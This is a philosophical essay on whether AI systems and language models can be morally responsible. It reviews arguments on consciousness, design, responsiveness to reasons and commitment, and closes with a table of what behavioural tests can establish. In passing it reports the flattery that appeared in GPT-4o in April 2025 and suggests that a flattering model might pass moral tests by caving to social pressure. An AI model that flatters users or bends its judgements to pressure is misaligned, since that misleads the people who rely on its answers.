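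Floridi and Sanders could accept this, since they use "accountable" differently and agree that blaming a program is senseless. But the argument shows only that some responses to a machine would be pointless. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) accepts that praise meant to make someone happy would be out of place for an agent without feelings. He argues, however, that such an agent could still be praiseworthy if it helped a stranger because helping was right.

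In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) denies that it could help for that reason. Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing. Suppose a zombie is standing on a woman's foot, and she asks it to move because it is hurting her. It moves, but Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason, because it has never felt pain. People need to have felt some pain, but not every kind. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. Véliz argues that for a machine that feels nothing, "values" are only items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance. It cannot care about anything, so it cannot act for moral reasons.

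Semler replies that we also have a concept of pain that doesn't depend on how pain feels, and that we use it when we think about other people's pain. A robot could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler compares the robot to a blind person who uses a device to identify colours. The blind person can learn that blue makes people feel calm, and it would be too strict to say that she has no concept of red.

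This is a good answer to the claim that the robot would not understand pain, but a weaker one to the claim that it would not care. Semler defines desires by what they make an agent do. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, and she need not have any special feeling of wanting it. But she wants the marker for the sake of something else, and it is less obvious that she could want anything for its own sake if she had never enjoyed or minded anything. A tired nurse may feel nothing and still give a patient painkillers because he is suffering. This shows that a moral act doesn't need a feeling at the time, but the nurse has had feelings before. Bernáth (2021) argues in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?* that most defenders of responsibility without consciousness rely on roughly the same argument, and that it doesn't establish their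 conclusion.

Véliz also doubts that programs could even imitate moral judgement. If a programmer instructed a machine never to make people cry, it wouldn't vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccinations, but there would always be another case she had not thought of. This is a fair criticism of programs that follow lists of rules, but language models don't work from such a list, and they readily answer that a child should be vaccinated even if it cries. Véliz also worries that calling machines moral agents would let their makers escape blame. This is a reason to be careful about calling them moral agents, but it isn't evidence that they are not.

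### Blaming a company

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that responsibility doesn't require consciousness, because people blame companies and companies have no feelings of their own. Courtenage asks instead whether an agent controls what it does, aims to do it, and knows what harm will follow. A chemical company that dumps waste in a river can meet all these conditions. Its committees compare the cost of dumping with the cost of proper disposal, its plans direct the staff, and its policies define harm. An intelligent machine seems to have counterparts to all of these, such as a procedure for ranking its options and a concept of harm learnt from examples.

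But a company acts through conscious people, and customers who boycott it can hope that its directors will feel ashamed, or at least worried. As Semler notes, a defender of the consciousness requirement can say that a company is a moral agent only because of its members.

Courtenage thinks the comparison between companies and machines fails for a different reason. Suppose Xavier secretly limits Yusuf's options to ones that hurt Zoe. Yusuf may still be responsible for what he does, because he may genuinely want to do it. But if Xavier plants the wish to hurt Zoe in Yusuf's mind, so that he cannot conceive of doing anything else, Yusuf is not responsible, even though the choice seems free to him. Courtenage argues that designers do the same to a machine. They choose its goal and how it makes decisions, because otherwise they couldn't rely on it to do what they want.

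Floridi and Sanders argue that artificial agents are free because they are not deterministic. Courtenage answers that a person who decides by rolling a die has chosen to use the die, whereas a machine's designers make that choice for it. A machine that can rewrite its own rules is no freer, because it uses the rules its designers gave it to decide what to rewrite. A company doesn't have this problem, because nobody designed the people who can change its policies.

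### Agents whose values somebody chose

The argument about rewriting rules would also imply that people aren't responsible for what they do. A woman who reconsiders the religion she grew up with also relies on habits of thought that she got from her parents and teachers. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, points out that judges do not require defendants to have controlled everything that formed their characters, since nobody would then be responsible for anything. Courtenage allows that a design might be loose enough to leave room for responsibility, but doesn't say how loose it would have to be. An example might be a robot whose only instruction is to make people happy and which has to learn how.

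Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä also compare designed agents to manipulated people. Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, replies that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility, though some theories make them much harder to build. If all that matters is how an agent works now, a well-made robot could be responsible as soon as it was switched on. If it also matters how the agent came by its values, the robot's makers might have to let it develop some for itself. Gudmunsen (2023) was more pessimistic in an earlier doctoral thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency*, arguing that designed systems are generally not autonomous enough to be responsible and that the most promising approach was to let artificial agents evolve.

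Today's language models fit the comparison with manipulation poorly. OpenAI trains its models to follow its Model Spec, which looks like strong design, but nobody at OpenAI chose the flattery that appeared in GPT-4o in April 2025. The absence of a designer's choice doesn't make the flattery the model's own, just as a change of character after a brain injury isn't the patient's own choice. It seems to matter more whether the agent can examine one of its own tendencies and reject it for a good reason.

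### Responding to reasons

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. Suppose that Aleks can take a quick way home that would injure a bystander or a slower one that would hurt nobody. He has to notice the danger to the bystander, count it as a reason against the quick way, and change his route because of it. He must also be able to choose differently if the facts are different, for example if the bystander has gone.

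On List's account, an agent has free will if it acts on beliefs and goals, has alternatives to choose from, and controls what it does through those beliefs and goals. Suppose List raises his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. His intention controls his arm if the arm would have stayed down without the intention and would also have gone up with it in similar circumstances. On this account, we should credit a machine with free will if the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent of this kind. A thermostat does not qualify, because a simpler explanation of its behaviour works just as well.

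List thinks responsibility requires both free will and an ability to think morally, which great apes largely lack even if they choose freely. List also suggests that free will comes in degrees, whereas Floridi and Sanders, as List reads them, tie it to "special internal states, enjoyed only by human and perhaps super-human beings".

Researchers have tried to test language models for responsiveness to reasons. In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Morgan Porter (2024) gave models moral dilemmas, then added personal relationships or social pressure to see whether they would revise their judgements. The models ran without randomness, so the same question always got the same answer. The models adjusted their choices, and Morgan Porter concluded that they had a functional kind of free will.

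But changing an answer under social pressure is a doubtful sign of responding to reasons. A judge who acquits a defendant because he is her cousin is not responding to a reason to acquit him. The flattering version of GPT-4o might have done well in a test that counted such changes. A better test would use pairs of cases that differ in only one respect. In one pair, that might be whether a man had stolen the money he was asking to keep, and in another, whether the user sounded annoyed. A model that responds to reasons should change its answer because of the theft but not the annoyance.

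*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and 19 versions of language models read about a patient whose own behaviour was harmful and rated how responsible the patient was for it on a five-point scale. The average rating was 4.42 for people and 4.43 for the models. This agreement did not extend to more morally loaded questions, and the models refused to act on their assessments. That isn't necessarily a fault, since many doctors would also refuse to give a smoker lower priority for treatment. Still, researchers have to test both judging and acting on a judgement, because they are separate abilities.

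*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that good answers to moral questions do not show that a model has the understanding or concern that would normally lie behind them. The warning is less serious for understanding if the tests are hard enough. Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's list of abilities, which includes following someone's explanation of why an act is wrong, giving one's own, and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. A model that did all this reliably in unfamiliar cases would have passed the kind of test teachers use to check whether students understand, though it might still not care about anybody.

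### Is good behaviour enough?

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, argues that people demand only good behaviour from one another. Nobody can see other people's motives, so we praise a helpful colleague without checking whether he only wanted to impress the boss. Blame hurts, so people learn to avoid it. Gogoshin concludes that anyone who can reliably follow the moral rules of their society is responsible, and that a robot could do this. Gogoshin accepts that a robot could not feel guilty or be forgiven, but replies that an agent can be responsible even if blaming it is always pointless.

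Gogoshin thinks that adults who constantly break moral rules lack the ability to follow them reliably, even though society treats them as responsible. This theory has the odd result that a lifelong swindler would not be responsible, while a polite delivery robot that never blocked the pavement might be.

People also care about motives when they find out about them. Suppose a family admires a man for visiting his elderly aunt every Sunday, then learns that he is after her money. They will stop admiring him, even though he visited as often as they thought. Gogoshin is right that people mostly judge what they can see, but they treat it as evidence of a person's motives.

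### Do language models mean what they say?

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that present language models cannot be responsible. Keshet holds that responsible agents make commitments, take their actions as their own, and have thoughts that mean something to them. A woman who thinks she sees a dog in her yard when there isn't one is mistaken, but a thermometer that reads 22°C in a freezing room is only broken, because the reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet thinks a language model's words are like the thermometer's reading. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word and usually picks one partly at random, which Keshet says is not choosing. It may tell one user that people ought to keep their promises and give another a justification for breaking them, without regarding either statement as binding.

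Models learn to predict human text, but companies also train them with reinforcement learning. A model therefore learns partly from the results of its own outputs, although people decide how to score them. Keshet leaves out reinforcement learning and says that sampling plays no part in training.

Describing a language model's mechanism doesn't settle whether it has beliefs. As List points out, one can also describe a person as a collection of cells exchanging signals, without mentioning beliefs. List cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that accurate beliefs might help a model to predict text, so whether models have any is largely an empirical question. Some evidence comes from a 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models had internal representations of where places are and when events happened. Keshet would answer that treating a model as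 if it had beliefs may be useful but doesn't make those beliefs meaningful for the model.

It is unclear what "meaningful for the model" requires. If it requires a feeling, Keshet's condition is a form of the consciousness requirement. If it requires only that a commitment guide what the model does later, some machines can partly meet it. A chatbot without memory cannot keep a promise to check a figure on Friday, but an agent that keeps notes could record the promise, check the figure, and tell the user if it had failed. Such agents, if reliable, would weaken Keshet's point about inconsistent statements, though they might still feel nothing about breaking a promise.

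Fenoglio argues in *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) that no such improvement could by itself make a model responsible. On this view, making a commitment means having a position in a social practice where other people can challenge you and you bear the consequences if you can't justify yourself. Behaviour can't prove that someone has this position. For example, a clever 17-year-old may understand a contract better than her parents, but courts generally won't hold her to it.

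Fenoglio uses this to respond to research on whether models can observe themselves. Jack Lindsey inserted representations of known concepts into models' internal activity and tested whether this affected what the models reported about their own states. He found limited and very unreliable introspection. Fenoglio argues that even perfectly accurate reports would not be commitments, although future institutions might be able to give machines the position needed to make commitments.

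The argument explains why a chatbot's apology doesn't settle a customer's complaint, since the customer still needs somebody who can pay. But deserving blame must depend on more than social position. Societies that practised slavery often denied enslaved people the right to make binding agreements, though those people understood promises as well as anyone. If a community can be wrong to refuse someone a position, some facts about that person must make the refusal wrong.

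### What tests of behaviour can show

Behaviour is good evidence for some of these conditions and almost none for others.

| Condition | Can tests of behaviour establish it? |
|---|---|
| Giving explanations and apologies | Yes |
| Changing after correction | Yes, if the tests continue after the conversation ends |
| Responding to moral reasons | Largely, with cases that vary relevant and irrelevant facts |
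| Control by the agent's own beliefs and goals | Partly; researchers also need to alter its internal states and see what changes |
| Having values of its own | No; this may depend on how people made it |
| Consciousness and feeling | No, at least not for a model that has learnt from people's descriptions of their feelings |
| A position from which it can make commitments | No; other people have to grant it |

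Nobody can prove that another person or a language model is conscious. But people have similar bodies and a shared evolutionary history, so each of us has good reason to think that others feel pain much as we do. A language model would talk about pain whether or not it felt any, because people talk about pain in the text it was trained on.

### A boundary or a stage?

Under Floridi and Sanders's definitions, a machine that acquired the right intentional states would become responsible. If Himma's and Véliz's arguments are correct, the boundary is between beings that feel and beings that don't, and a machine that could feel would be on the same side as people.

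Several of the other conditions come in degrees. A machine can respond to more or fewer moral reasons, its designers can leave it more or less freedom, and it can keep its commitments for an hour or a year. It might therefore become responsible gradually, as a child does. But if feeling is also necessary, a machine without it would not deserve even slight blame, however well it met the other conditions.

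It is reasonable to keep withholding blame from the language models now in use. Nobody has shown that they feel anything, many keep no record of a commitment after the conversation ends, and people can correct them without blaming them. This judgement could change as companies build agents with longer memories and more settled values.

A machine that became responsible might still differ from a person in other ways. Véliz assumes that every moral agent is also a moral patient, in which case people could not delete such a machine as freely as they delete a filter. Semler thinks there could be moral agents that feel nothing, and argues in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)* that their moral status and emotions would differ from ours, which is a reason to require humans to make certain decisions. Sentencing someone to prison might be one such decision, since the prisoner could reasonably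 want a judge who knows what it is like to lose something.

The company that made a machine would often have the most to gain from a finding that the machine was responsible. People outside the company should therefore examine the evidence, and they should give little weight to a confession by the machine.
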